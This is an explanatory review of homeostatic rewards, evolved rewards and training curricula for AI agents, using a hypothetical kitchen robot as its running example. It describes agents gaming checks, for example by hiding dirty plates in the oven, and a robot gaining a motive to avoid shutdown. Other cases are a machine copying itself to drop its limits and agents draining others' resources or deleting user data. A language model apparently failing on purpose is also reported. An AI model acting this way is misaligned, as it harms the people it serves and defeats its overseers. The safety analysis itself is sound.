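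In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku a number to keep near a target. At each step the number changed by a random amount between −5 and 3, and the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point for every unit it added, but lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target when the number was more than 10 away. The models saw all their past choices and rewards, and each ran every test 10 times, with 100 steps per run.

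Both models could mostly keep a single number near its target. With two independent numbers, they often started well and then drove one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding ever larger amounts, usually five more each time. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, although that number was already more than 10,000 above its target. The addition earned 325 points, but the penalty at that step was about 110,000.

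Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier answers, but they don't claim to know the cause. They don't report how often each failure occurred. Both models are from 2024 and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

More importantly for the proposal, nobody had trained these models on homeostatic rewards. They read the rewards as text and could ignore them. The experiment shows that describing a bounded objective to a model doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, but a model trained on such rewards might do better. The grid-world experiments did train agents on homeostatic rewards, but the results were no more encouraging. Pihlakas also mentions trials in which DQN did well 95% of the time and failed badly in the other 5%.

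### Why a satisfied agent might not rest

Now suppose that training works perfectly and the kitchen robot is exactly at its energy setpoint. Every day there is a 1% chance of a power cut that would leave it 6 units short. With squared distance, a shortfall of 6 means a drive of 36, so the expected drive from power cuts is 0.36. A backup battery that reduces the risk to 0.01% lowers this to 0.0036, and a second backup would lower it further. Each extra backup helps less than the last, but the benefit never reaches zero, so the robot has a reason to add another whenever doing so has no drawback for it.

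The cost matters to the robot only if it affects one of the robot's own variables. The family's savings don't, so the robot might spend all of them on batteries. A bounded need limits how much reward the robot can gain, but not how much of other people's property it will use to get that reward. Homeostatic rewards are useful because they let the robot act before a need arises, but this also gives it a motive to stockpile.

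A commenter on Pihlakas's post makes a similar objection, using the example of a machine whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The machine is lazy, so it wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty. But it could copy its code to a rented server, remove the laziness and let the copy build the fortress. Giving the machine other needs wouldn't prevent this, because it could meet them while the copy worked.

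Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A well-designed machine would also count any harm that the copy's work did to the machine's other objectives. The post acknowledges that instrumental goals, such as gathering money or guarding against future risks, can remain unbounded. It proposes diminishing returns for these goals so that the machine eventually turns to something else.

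This reply works only if the machine's objectives include the things that the fortress would damage. If the designers give the kitchen robot an objective to leave the household undisturbed, also with a squared penalty and a weight of 1, small disturbances will add very little penalty, because squared penalties are almost flat near the setpoint. To avoid the expected drive of 0.36 from power cuts, the robot would accept a daily disturbance of almost 0.6 units. The way the designers measure disturbance determines whether that allows a humming battery in the cupboard or a locked fuse box.

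Combining needs in a more lifelike way could make this worse. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n$ larger than $m$, and both larger than 1, partly because a strong need suppresses interest in everything else, as in their example that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. A robot built this way would be least considerate when its battery was low. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, raising the disturbance from 1 to 2 units lowers the robot's reward by 3 points when its battery is at the setpoint, but by only about 0.8 when the battery is 3 units low.

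Switching the robot off raises a related problem. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), the original homeostatic model keeps the internal state fixed while the agent is inactive. Under that assumption, a fully charged robot would lose nothing by being off. The paper drops this assumption, making the model more realistic for animals. But if a robot's battery drains while it is off and the robot is penalized for the drain, it has a direct reason to avoid being switched off. Byrnes called this kind of built-in self-preservation a terrible idea.

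Bounded needs remove one important danger, the pursuit of an ever larger quantity for its own sake. They probably make sense for machines of roughly human ability, and another commenter considers such machines the best use for them. But a more capable machine has more ways to make certain that its needs are met, and most of those ways affect things outside its needs.

### Who chooses the setpoints

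Physics determines some of the limits. A battery manufacturer knows which voltages damage a cell, and an engineer can measure the temperature at which a motor fails. But the viability zone within those limits is usually wide, and someone still has to choose a setpoint inside it. A robot that aims for 95% charge will spend more time charging and less time in the kitchen than one that aims for 40%.

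Other setpoints have no physical basis. The agent in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) tries to keep internal variables such as "stress" near their ideal values, and someone has to choose those values. The weights are even harder to choose, because they determine how much disturbance to the family is acceptable in exchange for a unit of charge. The designers have to make that judgment about human values, just as they would for a written reward.

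Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set these numbers for animals, and the proposal to evolve needs would also leave them to selection. Designers wouldn't have to set the numbers themselves, but selection would favor numbers that help the robot succeed in its training worlds, and those numbers may not suit the family.

### Machines that might suffer

If a machine's needs are real enough to make it care, leaving them unmet might be cruel. Man and Damasio say their machines would have "equivalents to feeling", and hope to use the machines to study consciousness. Selection would make the problem larger, because it could create thousands of agents that fail to meet their needs for every one that succeeds.

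One reply is that regulating a variable doesn't require experience. A thermostat has a setpoint, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers in a cold room. Man and Damasio treat feelings as something that arises in organisms capable of mental states, so a drive alone wouldn't be enough to produce them. Nerdist quotes them as saying that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never have full inner experience. But this shows only that the benefits don't depend on suffering, not that the robots wouldn't suffer, and it would be hard to rule out suffering confidently in a machine built to investigate consciousness.

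Designers can't settle the matter by looking at the rewards either. Yoshida's agent never receives a positive reward, even when it eats, while Keramati and Gutkin's fox gets 27 for its first meal. Yet both kinds of reward lead to the same best behaviour when the drive is the same. If negative rewards meant pain and positive ones meant pleasure, an agent with the first kind would be in constant pain and an agent with the second would enjoy eating, even though they behaved identically.

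Designers could reduce the risk by keeping deprivation brief and mild, but an agent that learns from its needs has to experience some shortfall. For a robot that only has to recharge on time, they could avoid the question by writing a rule that sends it to the charger when the battery is low.

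## Evolved rewards: selection as the designer

The kitchen robot's designers could use selection to choose its setpoints and weights. Researchers have run such searches in small simulated worlds since the early 1990s. The searches find useful rewards, including some that few people would have thought to write. But every search needs a measure of success that people choose.

### How selection finds a reward

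The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Create a population of agents. Each has an untrained policy and its own reward function, often just a few random numbers.
2. Let each agent live and learn. It adjusts its policy to collect more of its own reward.
3. Measure each agent's fitness, for example by how long it lived or how much it ate.
4. Discard the reward functions of the least fit agents and copy those of the fittest, with small random changes called mutations.
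5. Give each copy to a new agent with an untrained policy, and repeat from step 2.

The agents learn only from their own rewards, not from fitness. A robot with a large reward for facing the wall will learn to keep facing the wall until its battery runs out, and its reward function will disappear from the population. Offspring inherit the reward function but none of the parent's skills, so a reward function spreads only if new agents can learn useful behaviour from it within one lifetime.

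Some simulations replace steps 3 and 4 with rules of birth and death, so no program ranks the agents. Agents that run out of energy die, and those with plenty may reproduce.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the reward function that such a search is looking for:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h(A, r, E))\big]$$

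Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning method, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might live in. The history $h(A, r, E)$ is everything that happens while the agent learns in $E$ from reward $r$, and $F$ gives that history a fitness score. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score.

Fitness itself is an obvious candidate for $r^*$. If fitness can be written as a reward, no other reward could do better for an agent that instantly found the best policy for any reward. Real agents have limits, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-designed internal reward can partly make up for those limits. They therefore separate the designer's goals from the goals given to the agent. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, also treats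 the choice of reward as a design problem for "bounded" agents. A kitchen robot that can't plan far enough ahead to connect charging now with cleaning tonight may clean more if it is rewarded for charging.

The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. If the designers gave the robot a better learning method, the old reward might no longer be the best, and they would have to search again.

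### Thirst and closed boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one life to the next. Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so the agent has about 10 steps on average to reach the food and eat.

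The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

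A reward based only on fitness gives the agent nothing for a drink. The agent has to eat and then gradually learn that the earlier drink made the meal possible. With unlimited time it would learn this, but a small penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could increase its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were still empty, which might have looked like play to an observer at the time, and they were ready when the food arrived.

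These experiments support premise 2 because they show how a reward for something other than fitness can lead to higher fitness. They don't test evolution as a method, since Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a list. Singh and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards, which are signals that predict something good, as the smell of food predicts a meal.

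### Searching for a score that people choose

If designers can write down a fitness score, gradient ascent may improve it faster than evolution. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated how a small change in each reward would affect fitness, then adjusted the rewards in the direction that raised it. In the hunger and thirst world, this took more than 100 rounds but only minutes of computing. The resulting reward was almost as good as the one Singh and colleagues found, and the method was much faster than exhaustive search or a genetic algorithm. It works only if the formula for fitness is known and fitness changes smoothly with the rewards.

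Dabney and Barto also found that a sensible reward can fail badly. In a simple maze, they rewarded an agent at each location according to how promising that location was for reaching the goal. The agent apparently found a loop of fairly promising locations and stayed in it. It did no better than an agent with random negative rewards.

Eureka, a 2023 system, applies a similar search to simulated robots. A language model writes reward functions as code, the system trains a robot on each, and the model revises the code that leads to the best results on a human-supplied measure of task success. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, extended the approach to policies that run on real robots.

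The same arrangement appears in plans for humanoid robots that keep improving after delivery. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, describe a fast loop in which the robot acts and a slow loop, lasting hours to months, that updates the robot itself. The slow loop maximises a measure of the work's usefulness, which someone still has to define, minus penalties for changing too fast and losing old skills. Every update must also stay within safety limits.

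### Rewards for food, movement and fear

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used birth and death instead of a fitness score. Their agents move around a flat world and gain energy by eating. Hunger and age make death more likely, while more energy makes reproduction more likely. A child takes 40% of its parent's energy and inherits a mutated copy of the parent's reward function:

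$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the amount of food eaten in one step and $|a_t|$ is the strength of the agent's movement. Both weights started near zero, so the first agents had almost no incentive to eat.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for movement helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy later.

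Surprisingly, when the researchers added poison, which costs energy, most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. Normal food earned a larger reward, and the populations survived, so a harmful reward can apparently persist under selection if the harm is small enough. Rewards barely evolved in the smallest world, where food was so plentiful that agents lived about 19 times as long as usual.

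Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, then added predators, along with reward weights for seeing predators and other prey. Prey often evolved fear, in the form of a negative reward for seeing predators, and this fear was stronger when predators had larger mouths. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators. These prey also had a strong reward for seeing each other, and may have relied on staying in groups. Stationary pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent produced no fear.

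Selection can also weaken drives that people thought important. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) compares hand-set priorities for small e-puck robots with the values that evolved in three runs. The weight of hunger in exploration fell from 0.6 to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19. Another weight started at zero and ended at 0.53, 0.31 and −0.81.

These differences between runs are a problem for premise 3, at least if designers need to know which drives they will get. The same world and the same rules can produce agents that flee predators and agents that approach them. Designers could run the search many times and pick the result they liked, but they would be choosing the robot's drives themselves.

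### Unlearning a harmful reward

Evolved rewards might be most useful when circumstances change and an old reward becomes harmful. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this with simulated creatures called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and collect coins. The coins are useless, but Bailey initially set a reward of 0.3 for each one, the same as for a unit of food. The reward was 1 for producing a child and -1 for dying early.

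At first, 10 coins fell into the world every ten seconds. If this rose to 50 or more and the Ents could not learn, the population always died out, because collecting coins left too little time for food and reproduction. Bailey then raised the supply gradually to more than 100 and let some populations change their rewards through an algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation):

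1. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age.
2. When an Ent becomes a mother, the algorithm compares her actual total with the expectation.
3. If she has collected more than expected, her child inherits a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, both are slightly lower.

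The changes therefore come from the mother's experience, not from random mutation. Across the population, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, because Ents who collected many coins had fewer children on average, even though they passed on higher weights.

The table gives the share of populations that survived, based on 10 or 12 runs for each figure.

| What could change | Fast rise in coins | Slow rise in coins |
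|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and rewards | 83% | 80% |
| Behaviour, rewards and inherited body traits | 0% | 75% |

Learning with fixed rewards only delayed the collapse. In principle, those Ents could have earned more by ignoring some coins and living longer, but no population discovered this in time.

The experiment is good evidence that a population can abandon a reward its designer got wrong, though some populations die out first. When each coin drained energy and reduced fertility, 75% of populations survived if the poison was weak and the supply of coins rose slowly, but none survived if it was stronger and the supply rose quickly. A company might accept such losses in a simulator but would be unlikely to accept them in people's homes.

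RULE also left important choices to Bailey, who found the starting rewards by trial and error, kept the penalty for pain constant, and listed everything that could earn a reward. The algorithm could adjust the weight for coins but couldn't add a reward for anything not on the list.

Evolved rewards are also hard to interpret. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises while all its other rewards fall. The advantage of eating more could be that it starves a rival species that competes for space, though an observer might think the goal was food. Similarly, a designer who inspected the kitchen robot's evolved weights could see what the robot was rewarded for without learning why selection had favoured those rewards.

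### Selection without rewards

Some researchers leave out rewards altogether. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work by Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute. A small neural network controls each of their agents and never changes during the agent's life. Agents that gather more food and water have more offspring, and random mutations alter the offspring's networks.

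When food and water were far apart, agents with better sensors, such as a compass-like sense of direction, reliably evolved the ability to travel between them. In small worlds, an early accident or a harmful mutation could eliminate useful behaviour, while larger populations had time to recover. Walsman says the project isn't meant as a new way to engineer AI in the near term. But it shows that selection can produce purposeful behaviour without any reward function, so the case for evolving *rewards* has to rest on the advantages of learning within a lifetime.

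Selection might even make rewards less important over time. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) suggests that rewards first help a species discover what is worth learning. Mutations then let other information influence learning, and selection keeps the changes that make learning more efficient, so the species gradually depends less on reward. If this hypothesis is right, continued selection could weaken the needs that designers were counting on.

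### Can survival be gamed?

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to a language model. The model writes and runs code in a simulated network of computers, trying to free storage space. A program keeps the attempts that gained space and discards the rest. The researchers train the model to imitate the successful attempts, and the new version continues the search. In separate tests of the most successful of three lineages, the share of total space freed rose from 3.1% for the original model to 16.6% for the thirteenth version.

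Dodgson and colleagues claim that this design makes "proxy optimisation impossible", meaning that the model can't improve its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They argue that free storage is a real resource that can hold copies of the model and its training data, so a strategy that wastes storage destroys what it needs to survive.

This is true only if free storage is what people ultimately want. Even as a measure of survival, storage is a proxy, because the researchers kept the models running whether or not they gained much space. One lineage's twelfth version freed only about half as much space as its eleventh, and the researchers still trained a thirteenth. When a model made the network unusable, a program generated a new one, whereas an animal that ruined its habitat would not get a replacement. The model's instructions also stated the goal of freeing space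 for future backups, so selection was not the only influence on its behavior.

The models also developed an unplanned habit. Over time, more of their code eventually ran, but in two lineages the share that worked on the first attempt fell to zero during training. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail deliberately, because error messages provide information and each failure allows another try. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers gave every step of a successful run equal credit. Runs with failed attempts contained more steps, so the training data would contain many failures labelled as part of a success. Either way, the researchers stopped using code accuracy to measure performance.

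A more serious problem arises if people care about anything besides storage. Deleting a family's only copy of its photographs frees space, so it would count as a success under this selection rule. Dodgson and colleagues deliberately built a world in which the model had to unlearn its usual refusal to write potentially destructive code. Their design prevents gaming only in the sense that anything that gains storage counts as correct.

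### Fitness as a hidden specification

Someone always determines what selection favours. Sometimes the choice is explicit, as in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), which evolves simulated animals using a fitness formula. A nutritious bite adds 0.04 to fitness, a toxic bite subtracts 0.25, and being alive at the end adds 0.3. One toxic bite cancels out about six nutritious ones, and survival to the end is worth seven and a half. The formula also subtracts fitness for running a brain, which already uses the animal's energy. Choosing these terms and their weights involves the same kinds of judgment as designing a reward.

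An experimenter's choices are less visible when they take the form of rules for birth and death. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), an agent may reproduce once it has 85 units of energy, and it loses 30 for each child. No formula scores the agents, but these numbers help determine which ones leave descendants. Kanagawa and Doya chose how much energy their agents use partly to keep populations alive. When they raised the basic energy needed to stay alive by half, 30% of populations died out within about a million steps. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all of them died out.

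The kitchen robot's designers would have to decide which robots to copy. If they copy the ones with the fullest batteries, selection may favour robots that never leave the charger. If they use a measure of cleanliness or the family's approval, selection can favour robots that exploit the same loopholes as robots trained on a written or learned reward.

The main weakness in using premise 1 to argue for evolution is that if people can't specify their values in a reward function, they will have similar trouble specifying them in a fitness function. Evolving the rewards moves this problem from the inner loop to the outer loop.

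Fitness does have one practical advantage, since it can score a whole life instead of each step. A family could live with a robot for a year and then decide whether to keep it, without explaining which actions had mattered. This may well be easier than writing a reward for every moment, and selection could then find the detailed rewards that help a robot learn. But human judgment would enter through the family's decision rather than the robot's needs.

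### What one life can teach

The writer Gwern gives a more favourable account of selection in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Gwern finds outer and inner loops in many systems, including companies. The outer loop responds to real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, and limits how far the inner loop can go wrong. A company may follow a foolish plan for years, but it will go bankrupt if the plan loses enough money.

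The Ents fit this account well, since selection eventually corrected their reward for coins. But an outer loop reliably checks only the outcome it responds to. Death ends an animal's chances to reproduce, whereas a robot that isn't copied has only done badly on its designers' measure.

The outer loop is also extremely slow. Gwern imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is a single bit of information for millions or billions of decisions. Selection can still work by comparing many companies, but Gwern calls this kind of learning "horrifically expensive & slow".

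The experiments were feasible because they searched for only a few numbers. Kanagawa and Doya's runs, which evolved two main weights in populations of about 140 agents, took 10 to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor. With four weights and predators, a run took about 40 hours. Even in the 36-square world of hunger and thirst, testing each of the 3,240 reward functions for one life would take 243 million steps, and the researchers averaged over many lives. The Kempner worlds are much larger, with up to about a million squares and tens of thousands of agents, but their agents have small networks and don't learn.

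A kitchen is far harder to simulate, and a reward that covers a family's values would need far more than four numbers. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, a safe reward required at least 2.3 million bits of information about human preferences. If selection records only whether each robot's reward function survived, each life provides at most one bit, so the search would need at least 2.3 million lives, or about 190,000 years of kitchen work at one simulated month per life. Fast computers running many simulations in parallel might manage this, but for the bits to be about what the family prefers, a person, or a learned grader in place of one, would have to judge every life.

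## Curricula of environments: training worlds in place of instructions

Selection needs fewer lives if agents learn more in each one. One way to do this is to start agents in easy worlds and make the worlds harder as the agents improve. Supporters of evolved needs hope that such a curriculum will also let designers shape behaviour without describing it. For example, designers who want a robot to open doors could put its charger behind a door instead of defining "opening a door" in code.

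### From easy worlds to hard ones

A curriculum of environments usually works as a loop:

1. Pick a world that the agent can sometimes cope with, but not reliably.
2. Train the agent there.
3. Test it, ideally in similar worlds that it hasn't seen.
4. If it copes, make the next world harder. If it fails completely, go back to an easier one.

To see why this helps, suppose the kitchen robot has to cross the hall, open a door, move a chair, find the socket and plug itself in. If an untrained robot gets each step right one time in ten, it will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. Until then it gets no reward for charging, so it has nothing to learn from.

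If it instead starts next to the socket and only has to plug itself in, it will succeed after about ten attempts. Once it can do this reliably, it moves to a world where it must also find the socket, and so on. Over five worlds, it needs about 50 attempts in total to reach its first success in each, plus practice to make each skill reliable. This works only if the skills carry over from one world to the next and a person or program can find a suitable order for the worlds.

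### A curriculum for the kitchen robot

Suppose the robot's only reward is for its own upkeep, which means keeping its battery charge and motor temperature near their setpoints. The designers might use these worlds:

| World | Difficulty | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room | The battery drains. | Reach the charger in time. |
| Furnished flat | The charger is behind a door. | Open doors and remember routes. |
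| Dirty kitchen | Crumbs jam the wheels and strain the motors. | Sweep the floor. |
| Cluttered kitchen | Dirty plates cover the charging pad. | Clear the plates away. |
| Family kitchen | A simulated family switches on the charger only when the kitchen is tidy. | Keep the kitchen as the family likes it. |

None of these worlds has a reward for cleaning. In the dirty kitchen, the robot sweeps because crumbs damage its motors, and no program has to check whether the floor is clean. But the robot's needs cover only part of what the family wants. Bacteria on a chopping board don't harm the robot, and it could clear the charging pad by pushing the plates onto the floor.

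The family kitchen is supposed to cover everything else, which requires a program that determines when the simulated family is satisfied. If the program checks whether any dirty plates are visible, the robot can hide them in the oven. The designers have in effect written a reward for tidiness, which the robot receives as electricity.

### Scripted teachers, obstacle courses and games

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed training a machine in a simple simulated world that it would experience through text. A scripted teacher would set tasks and give rewards, starting with basic skills and building on them until the machine could learn from people. Programmers would have to write the early lessons.

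In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed automating much more of this work with "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for network designs, learning methods and training environments at the same time. That year Clune, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, a program that creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It makes random changes to existing courses, keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tests walkers on each other's courses.

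These exchanges led to improvements that a fixed order of courses might have missed. One walker had learned to shuffle over flat ground on one knee. On a course with stumps, its descendants had to stand up, and when POET moved them back to flat ground, they walked better than the original had. Training directly on the hardest courses generally failed.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied the idea to games in three-dimensional worlds. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, while a program kept choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The agents learned general skills from this variety of worlds and could make some progress in nearly all of the new games that the researchers had designed as tests. But XLand still gave each agent a description of its goal and a reward for reaching it, and the goals came from a set of possibilities that people had defined.

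### Language models that write their own training worlds

In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the programs that trained it. Each program, or environment, generates problems, calculates the correct answers and scores the model's attempts. A simple one produces lists of random numbers for the model to sort. The method, EvoEnv, depends on tasks where writing or checking a solution in code is easier than working out the answer in words. For example, a model that makes mistakes when sorting a long list can still write a program that sorts it correctly.

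EvoEnv starts with ten example environments. A new one has to pass several checks before it can train the model:

- The code runs, gives the same results when repeated, accepts the stored correct answer and rejects altered ones.
- The model reviews the code three times and finds no sign that it tests something other than the task it describes.
- The model solves at least one of eight sample problems, but not all of them.
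- The environment isn't too similar to earlier ones.

The model also earns reward for writing environments, and this reward is highest when it solves about 30% of the sample problems. If it always failed or always succeeded, every attempt would get the same score, and training would have no better attempts to reinforce. But eight problems give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. An environment that the model can solve 90% of the time has a 57% chance of passing this check.

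Shi and colleagues left the model's own review out of this reward so that the model couldn't increase its reward by writing code that merely passed that review. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that was already good at reasoning, EvoEnv raised the average test score from 72.4 to 74.8. Training on a fixed set of public problems or on fixed, hand-written environments lowered the score.

The gain is modest, but it suggests that a changing curriculum can help when a fixed one no longer does. The result gives less support to the kitchen proposal, because EvoEnv accepts only tasks that code can score. A model could write code that perfectly checks whether a list is sorted, but it would have much more trouble writing code that checks whether someone is a considerate housemate.

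Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tested a curriculum for AI agents that design rewards. The agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, and an evolutionary search favoured agents whose rewards taught the robot to walk forward. The walking task stayed the same in one version of the search, while in the other the researchers put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path after the first stage. They then tested whether the resulting agents could write a reward that taught the robot to jump, a skill the search had never scored.

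| | Same walking task | Growing obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on jumping | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Searches that produced jumping | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Computing cost, in millions of weighted tokens | 48.3 | 53.8 |

The scores also varied much less with the curriculum. But five searches of each kind are too few to show that the curriculum makes jumping more likely. If two of the ten searches were going to fail with or without it, both would be in the same group 44% of the time by chance. A growing obstacle may also be unusually good preparation for jumping, so the result doesn't show that just any series of increasingly difficult worlds would have worked.

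Other experiments in the paper changed the judge instead of the task. In one, AI reviewers scored papers by AI writers, and both improved during the search. Iacob and colleagues replaced a reviewer only when a challenger scored higher on a test that included real decisions to accept or reject papers. They kept these human decisions fixed so that the system's standards would not drift as it revised them.

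### Starting with dangerous worlds and moving to safer ones

In his series of posts *Shaping safer goals*, Richard Ngo looks for ways to influence an agent's motivations without relying on precise specifications. He describes the ideas as speculative brainstorming. One is a curriculum in which the worlds become safer as the agent becomes more capable.

Ngo orders four kinds of training from safest to most dangerous: answering questions in text, playing limited games, doing general tasks in large simulations, and competing with other agents. Competition may be the easiest way to produce intelligence, because rivals keep improving and so pose harder problems, but it may also teach deception and aggression. Ngo suggests starting with competition and moving the agent to safer training once it is competent, since the safer kinds might be hard to learn from mainly at the beginning, when the agent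 knows too little.

The plan works only if the agent loses the bad habits it learned earlier. Ngo is very uncertain about this and suggests removing the parts of the network responsible for its goals before the next stage. In the maze experiments by Brown and Young, the values that agents learned in their first stage of training persisted through the second, which is not encouraging. Developers of language models have also mostly used the opposite order, starting with text and adding reinforcement learning later.

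Ngo also suggests designing worlds in which agents earn more reward by obeying. Two agents, a planner and a worker, share a reward. Only the planner sees the full instructions, and it can send the worker only short commands. The instructions change partway through the task, so the worker has to keep listening. After many such tasks with many different planners, the worker might come to value following instructions for its own sake.

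The agent might also learn to obey only because obedience brings reward. Ngo therefore suggests giving instructions that often conflict with the agent's other motives, such as telling an agent that hoards food to give it away. This would be hard to combine with a reward based only on upkeep. A robot with no other reward would have a reason to follow an instruction that interfered with its upkeep only if obedience helped it recharge later.

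### Testing agents in a world without computers

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes using simulated worlds mainly for testing. Agents would grow up together in a "simbox" without knowing that it is a simulation. Developers would compare designs by how intelligent the agents became and how they treated each other, then use the best design to train a new agent outside the simbox.

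The simbox would resemble a historical or fantasy world with no computers. Cannell argues that what an agent can do depends heavily on what it has had the chance to learn. Someone with Einstein's abilities who grew up in a village in 400 BCE might have become a philosopher, but more likely a farmer. An agent that had never heard of computers would be very unlikely to hack its way out of one. Magic would replace technology, so that developers could see whether agents made discoveries and what they did with dangerous ones.

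Cannell worries more about religion than escape. Agents who believe that a god will reward or punish them after death have a selfish reason to be kind, so their kindness reveals little of what they care about. The designers would have to write belief systems without divine judgment, or with judgment based on something unrelated to kindness. Cannell also thinks the designers should save agents of moral worth instead of deleting them, and perhaps avoid or fake some of the agents' suffering.

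The need to keep agents ignorant rules out most of today's leading models, which start by learning from human text full of computers, simulations and safety tests. It also makes the test weaker evidence about the agent that developers release. Cannell expects minds to differ mainly because of the worlds they grow up in. If so, a design that produced kind agents in a fantasy village might produce something else when a new agent grew up with the internet. Developers also might never learn how agents would treat strangers if they tested them only in a village small enough to simulate with little compute.

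### The species that ate its young

*Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (Hahm, 2022) comes closest to the proposal to evolve needs, though its aim is greater intelligence rather than safety. Hahm wants to evolve "species" of general-purpose AI in simulated worlds without a fitness formula, because agents scored by a single number can find tricks that raise it. The agents would have to find food, survive and reproduce by themselves, motivated by bodily needs such as hunger, which could evolve along with their bodies.

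Hahm explains why the difficulty of such a world has to keep changing. If the world is too gentle, nothing pushes agents to improve, and if it is too harsh, they die out. A fixed danger no longer pushes a species to improve once it has adapted. Competition between species could keep the difficulty changing, because each improvement in one creates a new problem for the others. The world also has to be closed and its resources finite, or agents could move away from their competitors.

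Even without a fitness formula, the designer has many decisions to make. In Hahm's proposal, the designer chooses the materials of the world, the senses that agents can evolve, the resources each body part requires and the first organisms. All organisms must also have a drive to reproduce. Energy and materials need consistent rates of exchange so that agents have to "earn their success".

PolyWorld, an early simulation, shows what can happen when one of these rates is wrong. Its agents, controlled by small neural networks, could eat, mate, fight and move around a flat world. Their creator, Larry Yaeger, explains in *Polyworld Movies* that newborns originally came with a good supply of energy, none of it taken from their parents. If mating used 10 units and each newborn arrived with 100, for example, every birth would add 90 units to the colony, and an agent could get this energy by killing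 the child and eating the remains.

For a while, Yaeger got almost nothing but colonies of "indolent cannibals", which stayed in one place, mated, killed each other and ate the dead. Yaeger then made parents give some of their own energy to each child. Clusters of agents still formed occasionally, but the cannibal colonies never returned.

Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* lists a species that evolved to live on "a diet of its own children", almost certainly a reference to PolyWorld. Colonies of these agents became common because newborns got free energy, but eating the young was only part of what kept the colonies together. Similar colonies still appeared when Yaeger stopped dead agents from leaving any food, and he concluded that their main advantage was having mates nearby.

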